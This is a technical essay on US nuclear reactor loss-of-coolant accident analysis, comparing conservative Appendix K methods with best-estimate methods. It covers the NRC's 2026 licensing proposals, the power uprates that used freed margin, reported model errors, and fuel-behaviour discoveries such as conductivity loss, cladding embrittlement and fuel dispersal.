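An Appendix K analysis counts as conservative in this scheme. The IAEA keeps the realistic option mainly for accidents more severe than those a plant is designed to withstand, and for work such as writing operators' instructions, where a distorted sequence of events could mislead people.

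The combined option uses more pessimistic inputs than BEPU, but whether that makes it safer depends on how accurate the code is. In the earlier example, four plant conditions each affected PCT with a standard deviation of 50°F, and setting all four at their 95th percentiles added 329°F to the average result. Suppose the code's own error has a standard deviation of 100°F. The total standard deviation is √(4 × 50² + 100²) = 141°F, and the extra 329°F covers about 99 percent of outcomes. If the code's error is twice as large, the total is 224°F and the same 329°F covers only about 93 percent. The analyst reports the same temperature in both cases and can't tell which one applies without measuring the code's error.

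### Mixed methods in licensing

The NRC accepted a mixed method in 1983, when owners still had to comply with Appendix K. Under the staff paper SECY-83-472, a reactor vendor could use realistic models wherever Appendix K left a choice but had to keep the features Appendix K required, such as the 1.2 multiplier on decay heat. The vendor also made a realistic calculation without those features and estimated the 95th percentile of PCT. The PCT calculated with the required features could serve as the licensing value if it was higher than that percentile.

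Suppose the realistic calculation has a 95th percentile of 1350°F and the calculation with the required features gives 1600°F. The licensing value is then 1600°F, and the vendor has some evidence that it covers more than 95 percent of outcomes. If the calculation with the required features gave only 1300°F, it would not cover even the known uncertainty, and the vendor would have to add margin. An ordinary Appendix K calculation could not reveal this problem. But the check depends on the realistic code, and a phenomenon missing from both calculations would make both results too low.

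In 2011 Thomas Liang and colleagues proposed a "deterministic-realistic hybrid" method, which is almost the reverse of the IAEA's combined option. They kept the conservative equations of Appendix K but sampled plant conditions at random, then took a 95/95 limit from the results. They reported that this could lower the calculated PCT by up to about 100 K (180°F) compared with setting every plant condition to its worst value.

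The limit is lower because the analyst no longer assumes all the pessimistic plant conditions at once. In the four-condition example, that assumption gives a result 329°F above the mean, while the highest of 59 random runs is on average 231°F above it, or 98°F lower. With many more runs, the limit would be about 164°F lower than when all the pessimistic conditions are assumed together.

The hybrid uses statistics for plant conditions, where the data are best. It relies on conservative equations to cover the code's errors, so it doesn't need judgement-based ranges for the code's formulas. But it keeps the artificial sequence of events in Appendix K, so the 95 percent refers to plant states fed into a deliberately distorted model. A US owner also could not sample every plant condition under Appendix K, because the rule fixes the reactor's power and peaking factor.

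Besides assuming the required component failure, licensed BEPU methods keep some other inputs at bounding values. In Westinghouse's method, analysts sample many plant conditions but assume a low containment pressure and the largest permitted number of plugged steam generator tubes. Operators plug tubes that are too worn to use, so the number grows as a plant ages. An analysis that assumes the maximum therefore remains valid for years, whereas a random distribution would not represent the plant in any particular year.

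Fixing an input this way preserves the statistical guarantee only if the chosen value really is the worst one. Let T(x, y) be the temperature for sampled inputs x and a plant condition y, and let b be the bounding value of y. If

T(x, y) ≤ T(x, b) for every x and every permitted y,

then a limit that covers 95 percent of the results at b covers at least 95 percent of the results at any other y. But the worst value may depend on the sampled inputs. More emergency water might help after one break and make little difference after another, and a change in the timing of the accident can reverse an effect. Analysts can check a few combinations, though a condition with only two states, such as whether outside power is available, is easier to handle by analysing both and reporting the worse.

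### Choosing the method by frequency

In July 2026 the NRC proposed making the choice of method depend on how often an accident is likely to begin. The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define "design basis events" and "beyond design basis events" for reactor licensing generally. It responds to a May 2025 order in which the president told the agency to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The numerical thresholds are in a draft guide, DG-1454. In a letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) describes them as follows.

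| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| From 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis event | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with key uncertainties evaluated |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Non-credible event | None, unless another regulation requires it |

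In the middle band, analysts could count on safety-related equipment, which meets the strictest standards, and also on other equipment that the initiating event (whatever starts the accident, such as a pipe break) does not disable. They would still have to show adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins, and look for cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. This is close to the IAEA's realistic option but requires more evidence about uncertainty.

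A rough calculation shows why a regulator might accept less conservatism for rarer events. If an event happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and has a 5 percent chance of exceeding a limit, the limit would be exceeded once in 200,000 reactor-years. An event ten times rarer could have a 50 percent chance of exceeding the limit and still exceed it no more often. A best-estimate result that only just meets the limit might have roughly that chance of exceeding it. But if an event just below the 1-in-10,000 threshold had a 50 percent chance, the limit would be exceeded almost once in 20,000 reactor-years. The frequency threshold alone would not prevent that, so the requirement to evaluate uncertainties and justify margins has to.

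DG-1454 bases the frequency estimate on an upper 95 percent confidence bound rather than on the best estimate. An event that analysts think happens once in 50,000 reactor-years, but which could plausibly happen once in 5,000, would count as a design basis event. Greater uncertainty about frequency therefore leads to a stricter method, as it should in a safety rule.

For an event that has never happened, the bound follows from the same reasoning as Wilks' formula. If the true frequency is λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no events in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

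λ = 3.0/N

Showing that an event's frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without the event, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million. The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000. Analysts therefore can't move any event out of the design-basis category on operating experience alone, even if it has never occurred. They have to add other evidence, such as models of how pipes crack, and the uncertainty of those models then affects which method they may use.

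A large break that happens once in 100,000 years, the illustrative frequency used earlier, would fall in the middle band if the upper bound were also below 1 in 10,000. But section 50.46 separately requires owners to analyse breaks up to the largest pipe, so a low frequency would not excuse them from the LOCA analysis. The proposal has separate provisions on fuel that may break up in a LOCA. The new definitions would be compulsory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule took effect, though existing owners could adopt them voluntarily.

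The NRC considered putting events such as station blackout, a loss of all alternating-current power, in the design-basis category. It decided against this because it had learned from regulating these events that lighter treatment was adequate. It also chose to sort accidents by their initiating events instead of by complete sequences of failures, so that applicants would not need a full probabilistic risk assessment.

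An accident's category can depend on whether it is classified by the frequency of its initiating event or of the complete sequence. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and an independent pump failure follows it one time in 100. The complete sequence happens once in 100,000 years, but the initiating event is still common enough to be a design basis event. ACRS pointed out that the Licensing Modernization Project, an approach many advanced-reactor developers use, sorts accidents by complete sequences and has different cut-offs. The committee feared that applicants would confuse the two systems, especially since some terms have different meanings in each.

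The committee called the overall approach viable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each frequency band. This is probably its most important technical comment on the thresholds, because two events just on either side of the 1-in-10,000 line have almost the same frequency, but the rarer one would get the less conservative analysis even if it could release far more radioactive material.

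It also questioned DG-1454's statement that compliance with the existing licensing rules ensures adequate defence in depth at any plant. The committee agreed that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote those rules. But advanced reactors may use different coolants and rely on passive safety systems, while the rules reflect lessons from accidents and near misses at other kinds of plant. An advanced reactor might comply and still have a weakness that nobody has encountered, so the committee suggested a separate assessment for such designs.

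### Changing a method without prior approval

The proposal also addresses what happens after the NRC has approved an analysis. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an owner may make some changes to a plant without asking first, but normally needs a licence amendment to change a calculation method. The owner doesn't need an amendment if the NRC has already approved the new method for the purpose, or if the owner changes part of the existing method and the results are conservative or essentially the same.

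According to the NRC, its staff were cautious about this in 1997 because they held that an owner had to judge a plant change using the same valid method before and after it. Otherwise, switching to a realistic model could hide the temperature rise from a power increase, as in the earlier example of a plant whose licensing result stayed at 2150°F.

The proposed section 50.221 would let owners change methods themselves if the NRC had approved their programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with experiments, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far the results could be from the truth. The programme would be optional, and its checks would have to be more thorough where a calculation error would be more dangerous. Owners could use a new method only after it passed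 those checks.

The NRC would therefore review an owner's process for deciding whether a model is credible, rather than each model. It says that reactors and their physical behaviour differ too much for a single generic process, so each evaluation method would need its own approved process. ACRS understood the change to apply to models of low or medium risk. The Food and Drug Administration has issued similar guidance for computer models, and the aviation industry is developing a standard.

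The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from replacing old methods with better ones. A more accurate code usually gives a lower temperature than an old conservative one, so its result is neither conservative relative to the old result nor essentially the same, and the owner has to go through a full review. The cost of that review can lead owners to keep using a worse model.

However, a sound process does not guarantee a sound result, as the spread of upper limits in the BEMUSE exercise showed. A reviewer of an individual model can ask about its ranges, equations and corrections, as the NRC did in its 139 questions to Framatome. Under section 50.221, the owner's staff would have to ask such questions about later changes. The process would be much safer if it required tests against experiments that nobody had used to develop or adjust the new model.

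The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about how useful the new route would be for advanced reactors. The agency thinks it could be particularly useful, because owners could improve their methods as operating data came in, without repeated full reviews. The committee thinks it may be difficult for these reactors, because they lack the experience and test data to validate a model, and it judged that the draft guidance was aimed largely at existing plants. The committee has the better argument for a reactor's first years, because a validation programme can't supply missing experiments, although it could become useful once the data exist.

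A related amendment would let owners use risk calculations to justify some plant changes without prior approval. According to ACRS, a change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the calculated frequency of core damage, and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to that of a large early release of radioactive material. The owner would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth. The committee complained that the draft guidance gives detailed numerical limits but little help in judging whether a change meets the last two conditions. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review an amendment. The committee recommended that the agency focus on the same judgement in early audits of changes that owners had approved themselves, and revise the guidance if necessary.

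### From proposal to final rule

The committee supported the rulemaking "at a high level". It welcomed justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. It was also concerned that the breadth of the changes and the speed of the work might have introduced contradictions, and asked the staff to check for them before finalizing the rule. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion.

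The proposal is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, 87 days later than planned, and the public had until 31 August to comment. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave 20 April as the planned date for the proposal and 23 November for the final rule. The NRC does not appear to have issued the final rule by late November 2026, so the thresholds and section 50.221 remain proposals.

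Other rules under the same presidential order show that the text could still change. The NRC dropped planned limits on representation by nonlawyers from its final rule on contested licensing hearings, published on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). After criticism of another rule, which lets applicants reuse safety data from government reactor projects, it added a subsection clarifying that safety standards would stay the same. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also describes the agency's loss of staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the people who had left were the most senior and experienced. Audits of owners' validation programmes would need such people, because the hard part is recognizing when a well-documented model is wrong.

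The advisory committee's role may also shrink. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that on 17 November the NRC published a rule that would limit the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee would lose its authority to recommend rulemakings to the Commission and to get a response within 90 days, though the Commission could still ask it to review a particular subject.

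## How plants used the margin after 1988

When a realistic calculation lowers the licensing result, the owner can use the freed margin to run the plant harder. The LOCA limits mainly constrain the hottest spot in the core, where

peak local power = average local power × peaking factor

Suppose the fuel rods produce 18 kilowatts per metre on average and the peaking factor is 2.0, so the hottest spot produces 36. If a new analysis shows that 39.6 would be acceptable, the owner can raise the power of the whole reactor by 10 percent, or keep the total power the same and let the peaking factor rise to 2.2.

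A higher peaking factor is useful even if a plant doesn't raise its power. It allows longer cycles between refuelling shutdowns, which require more fresh or more highly enriched fuel that runs hotter than the older fuel beside it. It also lets designers shift power away from the edge of the core, so that fewer neutrons strike the reactor vessel and make its steel brittle. The 1988 notice in the Federal Register described this as a safety benefit, since a brittle vessel is more likely to crack when cold water hits it. But the notice also listed uses of the margin that would weaken the emergency equipment, such as relying on fewer or smaller components and slower-starting diesel generators.

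Liang's *Development of an Appendix K Version of RELAP5-3D* cites a 1987 NRC estimate that lowering peak cladding temperature by 100°F could allow 10 percent more power, or 1 percent for every 10°F. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) gives a rate of about 15°F for each percent of power, so a 100°F reduction would allow just under 7 percent.

Neither rate can hold over the whole margin. In the earlier invented example, an owner used up 580°F of margin by raising power, which would take an increase of 39 to 58 percent at these rates. Turbines, pumps and the limits on heat flow in normal operation would prevent that. In 1988 the NRC expected existing plants to gain no more than about 5 percent, which would use 50 to 75°F. Even that gain was worth $18 million to $127 million per plant in replacement energy. Westinghouse plants had the most to gain because LOCA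 limits restricted most of them, while most General Electric plants could already get relief through the SAFER code.

### Comparing results for the same plant

For four-loop Westinghouse plants, the Appendix K model discussed earlier gave 2175°F and the CSAU demonstration gave 1572°F. The two calculations also assumed different plant conditions, so the method alone does not explain the 603°F gap. *Use of Best Estimate Codes for Analysis of PWR Large Break LOCA* reports that realistic results were similar to earlier licensing results when the assumed conditions were similar. It attributes differences from US realistic calculations to the lower peak fuel rod power in the US calculations.

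An owner can also gain a lot of margin by moving from one conservative model to another. Liang reports that a 1981 calculation for the Maanshan plant in Taiwan gave a PCT of 2170°F. A later Westinghouse model called BASH, which also followed Appendix K, gave 1725°F, a reduction of 445°F. For comparison, Liang says the gain from a realistic method can exceed 200 K (360°F). The original calculated margin of 30°F was therefore a poor measure of how close the plant was to danger.

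Liang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running a realistic version and an Appendix K version of the same code, RELAP5-3D, on the same experiments. The results for three LOFT tests, converted from kelvins, are:

| LOFT test | Measured PCT | Realistic version | Appendix K version | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-3 | 1157°F | 1229°F | 1511°F | 282°F |
| L2-5 | 1443°F | 1338°F | 1562°F | 224°F |
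| LP-LB-1 | 1795°F | 1863°F | 1958°F | 95°F |

The Appendix K version predicted a higher temperature than was measured in all three tests. The realistic version's prediction was 105°F too low for L2-5, which is why an owner has to add the uncertainty before comparing a realistic result with the limit. The two versions' predictions were closest in the hottest test. Three tests can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a conservative model has the same surplus near 2200°F as at lower temperatures.

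The NRC approved Westinghouse's realistic large-break method in 1996, eight years after the rule. Before the approval, Fineman, Atwood and colleagues reviewed the method for the NRC in *Westinghouse Code Qualification Document for Best Estimate Loss of Coolant Accident Analysis* (1996), including the company's study of whether errors in the code compensated for one another.

Owners then wanted more margin for small breaks too. In *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model*, Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) cite demand for higher power and more flexible operation as a reason to extend Westinghouse's realistic method to breaks of every size. They add that Appendix K calculations for small breaks "artificially" challenged the oxidation limit at some plants. When the NRC later analysed a proposed risk-informed ECCS rule, it again considered power increases and slower diesel starts as uses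 for the margin.

### The 2 percent power allowance

Owners could also raise a reactor's licensed power without a realistic LOCA model, by measuring its actual power more accurately. Appendix K required them to assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, mainly to allow for error in measuring it. Operators calculate the power from a heat balance, which depends on the flow of feedwater, the water that enters the steam generators. Most plants measured this flow from the pressure drop across a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe. In the 1990s a company called Caldon offered a more accurate ultrasonic meter, which timed sound pulses crossing the water. The owner of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas used it to obtain an exemption from the 102 percent assumption and an increase in licensed power.

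The NRC expected more such requests, so it changed the rule in 2000. Owners may now assume as little as 100 percent of licensed power, rather than 102 percent, if they can show that their instruments are accurate enough. The 1974 record did not explain the extra 2 percent. The AEC staff's 1973 draft had tied it to instrument error alone, and the NRC could not find out when or why the final wording became broader. The NRC concluded that the 2 percent was meant to cover only error in measuring power. That reading was reasonable but also convenient, since the allowance would have been harder to reduce if it had served any other purpose.

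To see how the change works, suppose a new meter is accurate to 0.6 percent. The owner keeps the analysed power the same and solves for the new licensed power:

new licensed power = 1.02 ÷ 1.006 × old licensed power = 1.014 × old licensed power

The reactor can produce 1.4 percent more power with no change in the calculated peak cladding temperature (PCT). But the reactor actually runs at higher power, so at the NRC's rate of 15°F per percent, a real accident would reach a temperature about 21°F higher. The owner has slightly reduced the real margin without changing the calculated margin.

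NEI, the industry association, argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power meant better safety overall. The NRC did not accept this, because a power increase could reduce other margins, though probably only slightly. NEI also proposed that owners whose instruments had an uncertainty above 2 percent could offset the excess against other conservative assumptions in Appendix K. The NRC refused to let owners apply Appendix K "piecemeal". An owner who wanted credit for those assumptions would have to develop a realistic model and account for all the uncertainties.

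The increases were small. The NRC (2000) expected them to be "usually on the order of one percent". The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania applied for an increase in 2017, and the NRC allowed each of the plant's two reactors to go from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat, an increase of about 1.66 percent.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had supported the change in principle but warned that its effects went beyond the LOCA. Its *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) predicted that owners would make the same reduction in their other accident analyses. *Rulemaking Plan* (Travers, 1999) had already listed 13 entries in the NRC's review manual that used the 102 percent figure, covering events such as a seized coolant pump and a loss of feedwater. The committee also said that higher power at "flow-limited" plants would reduce the margin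 to the fuel's limits in normal operation, and that nobody was considering that loss as part of the rule change.

The NRC answered that the rule did not by itself raise any plant's licensed power. Each owner still needed a licence amendment, and the agency expected the application to show that the other accident analyses were suitable for the higher power. This was a sensible safeguard for individual plants, but it did not address the committee's broader request that the staff define terms such as "margin" and "conservative" quantitatively. The committee wanted these definitions so that the staff could work out how much safety an owner gives up by relaxing an assumption.

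### What reported errors say about calculated margin

At least once a year, owners must report every change or error that affects the calculated PCT. They must also report within 30 days if the changes total more than 50°F, counting increases and decreases alike. When the NRC proposed the rule in 1987, some commenters wanted to report only errors that raised the temperature, or to set the threshold at 100°F. The NRC rejected both ideas, although its 50°F threshold was already looser than the previous 20°F.

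Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much such corrections can add up to. In FENOC's *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models* (2000), its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, gave a large-break PCT of 2161°F for Unit 1, only 39°F below the limit. The plant was using an Appendix K model, and the result included these adjustments:

| Change or error | Effect on PCT |
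|---|---|
| Gap at the hot-leg nozzle | −111°F |
| Error in core pressure | +73°F |
| Error in the reaction of zirconium with water | +72°F |
| Assumed power distribution | +43°F |
| Heat from metal structures | −25°F |
| Six smaller items | +22°F |
| Net change | +74°F |
| Sum regardless of direction | 382°F |

Four of these adjustments were each larger than the remaining 39°F of margin. Without the 111°F reduction for the nozzle gap, the total would have been 2272°F, above the limit. Finding one more error, even in an NRC-approved model, can therefore eliminate a calculated margin of a few tens of degrees.

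The list of small-break changes at the same plant shows why the rule ignores direction. One entry, for emergency water injected into the broken loop, raised PCT by 150°F, and another, for an improved condensation model, lowered it by 150°F. The two changes cancel, but the rule counts them as 300°F. A regulator who saw only the net change would not have known that the unchanged result depended on the new condensation model being right.

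FENOC planned to reanalyse both units by June 2002 because it wanted to raise their power. FENOC's *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models* (2004) gives lower large-break results, 1996°F for Unit 1 and 2044°F for Unit 2. But the small-break result for Unit 2 had risen from 1962°F to 2105°F, so that reactor now had less margin for a small break than for a large one.

Changes since the previous year's report had lowered the Unit 1 figure by a net 22°F, to 1996°F. FENOC still had to report them within 30 days, because their sizes, ignoring direction, added up to 100°F. Under the 100°F threshold that some commenters had wanted, FENOC would narrowly have avoided this requirement. The company planned to use Westinghouse's realistic model at Unit 1 from spring 2006, if the NRC approved.

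The list shows that corrections to a working licensing model can be as large as the 50 to 75°F of margin that a 5 percent power increase would use. It covers only one plant, so it cannot show how common large errors are, and it mixes mistakes with deliberate improvements.

### Whether owners should have kept the surplus

The critic who told the NRC that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms also called the new rule illegal, arguing that it served only to save money. The critic cited the Reed Report, a 1975 internal General Electric study that had found small safety margins and a poor understanding of the physics. If the NRC gave owners credit for extra margin, the critic wanted it to do so plant by plant.

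The NRC replied that the Reed Report had been right about 1975, but that later research had shown large margins. It preferred a general rule because this allowed wider technical review and more public participation. The agency conceded that cost savings might have been one factor, but its main argument was still that unnecessary margin could take resources away from better safety measures.

That argument is only partly convincing. The rule didn't require owners to spend their savings on safety, and the NRC said the safety benefits were difficult to quantify. Reduced neutron damage to the reactor vessel is a more concrete benefit, but only at plants whose owners use the margin for that purpose. Still, the distortions in Appendix K calculations show that large conservatisms can do harm.

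Commissioner Asselstine had asked whether the NRC should forbid power increases until it resolved the outstanding questions about severe accidents. A reactor at higher power contains more short-lived fission products, such as iodine and xenon. The amounts of long-lived ones, such as strontium and caesium, depend on the total energy the fuel has produced. The NRC therefore calculated that raising power by 5 percent would increase the radioactive material at risk in a meltdown by less than 5 percent. It called the change negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much of that material would escape.

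The NRC was probably right about a single 5 percent increase at a plant with several hundred degrees of real margin. But checking that each increase is small compared with the uncertainty is a poor test for a series of them, because each one can pass while the total keeps growing. An owner might get 5 percent from a realistic LOCA analysis, 1.4 percent from a better flow meter and a higher peaking factor from a later model, while errors in the codes and discoveries about the fuel also reduce the margin. The NRC recognized this problem when it made owners add up their model errors, and a similar running total of the margin each plant had used would have been sensible.

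## Fuel discoveries that reduced the credited margin

Plants lost margin when owners chose to raise power, and also when researchers learned more about irradiated fuel. Some discoveries showed that fuel temperatures would be higher than the codes had calculated. Others showed that cladding fails at temperatures or oxidation levels below the regulatory limits. An owner can correct a code that gives too low a temperature, but if a limit is too generous, an unsafe core can meet it even when the calculation is perfectly accurate.

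Most of these discoveries concern burnup, the energy that fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, measured in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). According to the NRC, power reactors were reaching twice the burnup by the mid-1990s that was expected when the LOCA rules were written. The agency suspected that the rules might need revision and adopted a research plan in July 1998. The US burnup limit is now 62 GWd/t, averaged over the length of the most heavily irradiated rod.

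### Fuel that conducts heat less well

Heat moves through uranium dioxide mainly as vibrations of its crystal lattice. Fission leaves foreign atoms, damaged crystal and gas bubbles, which impede these vibrations. The fuel's thermal conductivity therefore falls with burnup, and the pellet has to get hotter to release the same power. For a solid pellet with even heating and constant conductivity,

centre temperature − surface temperature = q ÷ (4πk)

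where q is the power per metre of rod and k is the conductivity. On average, the pellet is hotter than its surface by half this difference. At 36 kilowatts per metre and a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per kelvin, the average excess is 477 K. If conductivity falls by 20 percent, the excess rises to 597 K, so the pellet is on average 120 K (215°F) hotter when the pipe breaks. Some of this extra heat then flows into the cladding and raises the blowdown peak.

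Older fuel usually runs at lower power, which can cancel the effect. Stored heat depends on power divided by conductivity, so a 20 percent fall in conductivity does not raise it if power has also fallen by 20 percent. The problem arises when fuel has lost conductivity but still runs near peak power. Older codes missed this because they treated irradiated fuel as conducting heat about as well as fresh fuel, which was a smaller error at the burnups of the early 1970s. An analyst who used such a code to find the worst stage of the fuel's life could pick the wrong one.

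The NRC issued an information notice about the problem on 8 October 2009. In December 2011, Westinghouse told the NRC that the effect could raise PCT by more than 100°F at one of its pressurized water reactors. In a second notice, on 13 December, the NRC warned that correcting the error could push calculated PCT above 2200°F at a number of plants. The agency then asked 11 plants to analyse the effect. It said in a news release, reposted by beSpacific, that Westinghouse's realistic fuel models might not have accounted for it. IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants* cited a newspaper report that some reactors might have to run at lower temperatures and produce less electricity.

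A BEPU analysis could have accounted for this surprise only if the analyst had chosen a wide enough input range. Fuel conductivity was one of the seven parameters that the CSAU group sampled for blowdown. But if an analyst samples values within 10 percent of the fresh-fuel figure and the true value is 20 percent below that figure, every run starts with too little stored heat.

The consequences would have been moderate for a plant with some calculated margin. Suppose its 95th-percentile peak cladding temperature was 2150°F, with the standard deviation of 173°F implied by the CSAU blowdown results. About 2.7 percent of large breaks would exceed the 2200°F limit. If the correction raised every result by 100°F, nearly 9 percent would exceed it. The plant would no longer meet the 95 percent standard, but most large breaks would still stay below the limit.

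An Appendix K model would probably have covered a 100°F error in the reflood peak, where its surplus was several hundred degrees. It was less well protected in blowdown, because the calculation of stored heat used the same faulty conductivity. The blowdown result would have depended mainly on other pessimistic assumptions, such as the ban on a return to nucleate boiling.

Outsiders could not check all the corrections. When subcommittees of the NRC's advisory committee discussed the older fuel codes, they closed some presentations to the public to protect vendors' and plant owners' proprietary information.

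### Cladding that tolerates less oxidation

Cladding corrodes slowly in normal operation. The reaction between zirconium and water releases hydrogen, and the metal absorbs some of it. In a LOCA, this hydrogen causes oxygen to embrittle the normally ductile inner layer of the wall faster. A tube that has spent years in a reactor can therefore become brittle after less oxidation than a new one.

Tests at Argonne National Laboratory, with related work at the Kurchatov Institute in Russia and the Halden reactor in Norway, showed that the original limits were not always low enough. The NRC concluded that cladding that stays below 2200°F and 17 percent oxidation may still be brittle after the quench. Its draft guidance replaces the single oxidation limit with one that depends on hydrogen content. It keeps 2200°F as the upper temperature limit, but some cladding may need a lower limit.

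A BEPU analysis would not have revealed this problem. Suppose the 95/95 tolerance limit for oxidation is 12 percent, but one rod becomes brittle at 10 percent. The analysis still meets the 17 percent criterion, and more runs would make the oxidation estimate more precise without showing that the criterion is too high for that rod.

Appendix K gives some protection because overstating temperature also overstates oxidation. For cladding held at a constant temperature, the Cathcart-Pawel equation makes oxidation proportional to

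√t × e^(−10,050/T)

where t is time and T is the temperature in kelvins. Over the same period, cladding at 2200°F gains about 1.7 times as much oxide as cladding at 2000°F. If a conservative model overstates the temperature by 200°F throughout the hot period, a calculated 17 percent corresponds to about 10 percent in reality. That would be just enough for the rod in this example, but not for one that becomes brittle at 7 percent.

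Once researchers know how the limit varies with hydrogen, BEPU is the better tool, because an analyst can compare each rod with its own limit. *Industry Application ECCS / LOCA Integrated Cladding/Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Zhang, Szilard and colleagues, 2017) linked models of core design, fuel behaviour and the accident for a plant based on the South Texas Project, and estimated how much hydrogen the cladding would absorb as burnup rose. Peak temperature and oxidation stayed within the limits the NRC was then proposing, with margin to spare. This suggests that the discovery did not make that kind of plant unsafe, though the study covers only one model plant.

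The ruptured part of a rod was a harder case because steam enters through the hole, and the surrounding metal can absorb so much hydrogen that it loses its ductility even if the rest of the rod stays ductile. The NRC tested ballooned and ruptured samples and found that limits based on the hydrogen already in the rod still left this region reasonably strong, provided the analyst allowed for the thinner wall and for oxidation on both sides. It decided to apply one set of limits to the whole rod. As in 1973, nobody could calculate the forces on a rod precisely enough to determine how much strength it needed. The agency therefore preferred to preserve ductility where possible, since shattered cladding would harm cooling more than a few rods broken in two.

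### Oxygen from the inside and breakaway oxidation

The original criteria require analysts to count oxidation of the inner surface where a tube bursts. But in irradiated fuel, oxygen can also reach the cladding from inside an intact tube. The pellet swells until it touches the cladding, and a bonded layer containing oxygen forms between them. In a LOCA, some of this oxygen can diffuse into the cladding and make it more brittle.

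Suppose, as a high-end illustration, that the inside of the cladding took up oxygen as fast as the outside. A calculated oxidation of 9 percent would then become 18 percent. If the cladding was really near 1950°F, a conservative model would need to overstate its temperature by about 250°F to offset that doubling. The conservatism in Appendix K could have covered the inner oxidation if that were the only effect, but absorbed hydrogen uses up some of the same margin. A BEPU analysis would have missed the inner oxidation unless the analyst had added it to the model.

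Breakaway oxidation depends more on how long the cladding stays hot. The oxide that forms in high-temperature steam is normally dense and protects the metal beneath it. After long enough, its crystal structure changes and it cracks, so oxidation speeds up and hydrogen enters the metal. The cladding can then become brittle quickly. All zirconium alloys eventually undergo breakaway oxidation, but the NRC's research found that the timing depends on the alloy and on manufacturing details such as surface roughness.

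A temperature surplus is therefore less suited to protecting against breakaway than against the other cladding effects discovered. Appendix K slows reflood in the calculation, so it may overstate how long the cladding stays hot. But the original criteria did not set a time limit to prevent breakaway, so a long calculated heat-up would restrict the plant only if it also raised PCT or oxidation enough to threaten a limit. A BEPU analysis would have had the same gap, even if it estimated the duration perfectly.

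### Fuel that breaks up and leaves the rod

Fuel fragmentation, relocation and dispersal (FFRD) is the discovery that matters most for plans to use fuel longer. In a LOCA, the hot cladding softens while the pressure outside it falls, so the gas inside can make it balloon. Highly irradiated pellets can break into small pieces, which can slide down into the balloon and escape if it bursts. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the fuel to stay in the rod even after a ductile rupture. Nobody then knew about fine fragmentation, which would not have happened at the burnups of the time.

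Experiments in the early 1980s revealed that fuel can fragment and relocate into the ballooned part of a rod, concentrating heat there. If the balloon doubles the tube's internal cross-section and fragments fill 70 percent of the space, that stretch of rod holds about 40 percent more fuel than before and produces about 40 percent more decay heat. Appendix K's assumptions about power and operating history already overstate the heat from fission products by 26 to 38 percent, and the model is conservative in other ways as well.

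In 1984 the NRC opened a generic safety issue on relocation, "Fuel Crumbling During LOCA". The NRC found that the known conservatisms in Appendix K would more than offset the extra heat. It gave the issue low priority in the early 1990s and dropped it in 1995, expecting the newer realistic models to represent relocation explicitly. This is the clearest case of Appendix K's conservatisms compensating for an unexpected effect. A realistic model without relocation would have lacked the same protection, so omitting relocation, which had been tolerable under Appendix K, mattered more after the change of method.

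Before 2006, research had not suggested that fuel might also leave the rod. In tests at Argonne that year, rods with local burnups up to 64 GWd/t lost about one pellet's worth of fuel. In a test at Halden that April, a segment with a local burnup of 91.5 GWd/t lost a large amount of fuel from above the rupture, and more than 40 percent of the segment's fuel was almost powder.

The Halden sample was far beyond normal use, so in 2008 NRC researchers thought the limit of 62 GWd/t was probably low enough to prevent significant fuel loss. But a 2021 research letter put the start of significant fine fragmentation at 55 GWd/t. That threshold is deliberately cautious, but some licensed fuel can exceed it. NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) cited predictions, based on cautious thresholds, that a large break might disperse 1 to 3 percent of the core's fuel at current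 burnups, or 1 to 3 tonnes in a core containing 100 tonnes of fuel.

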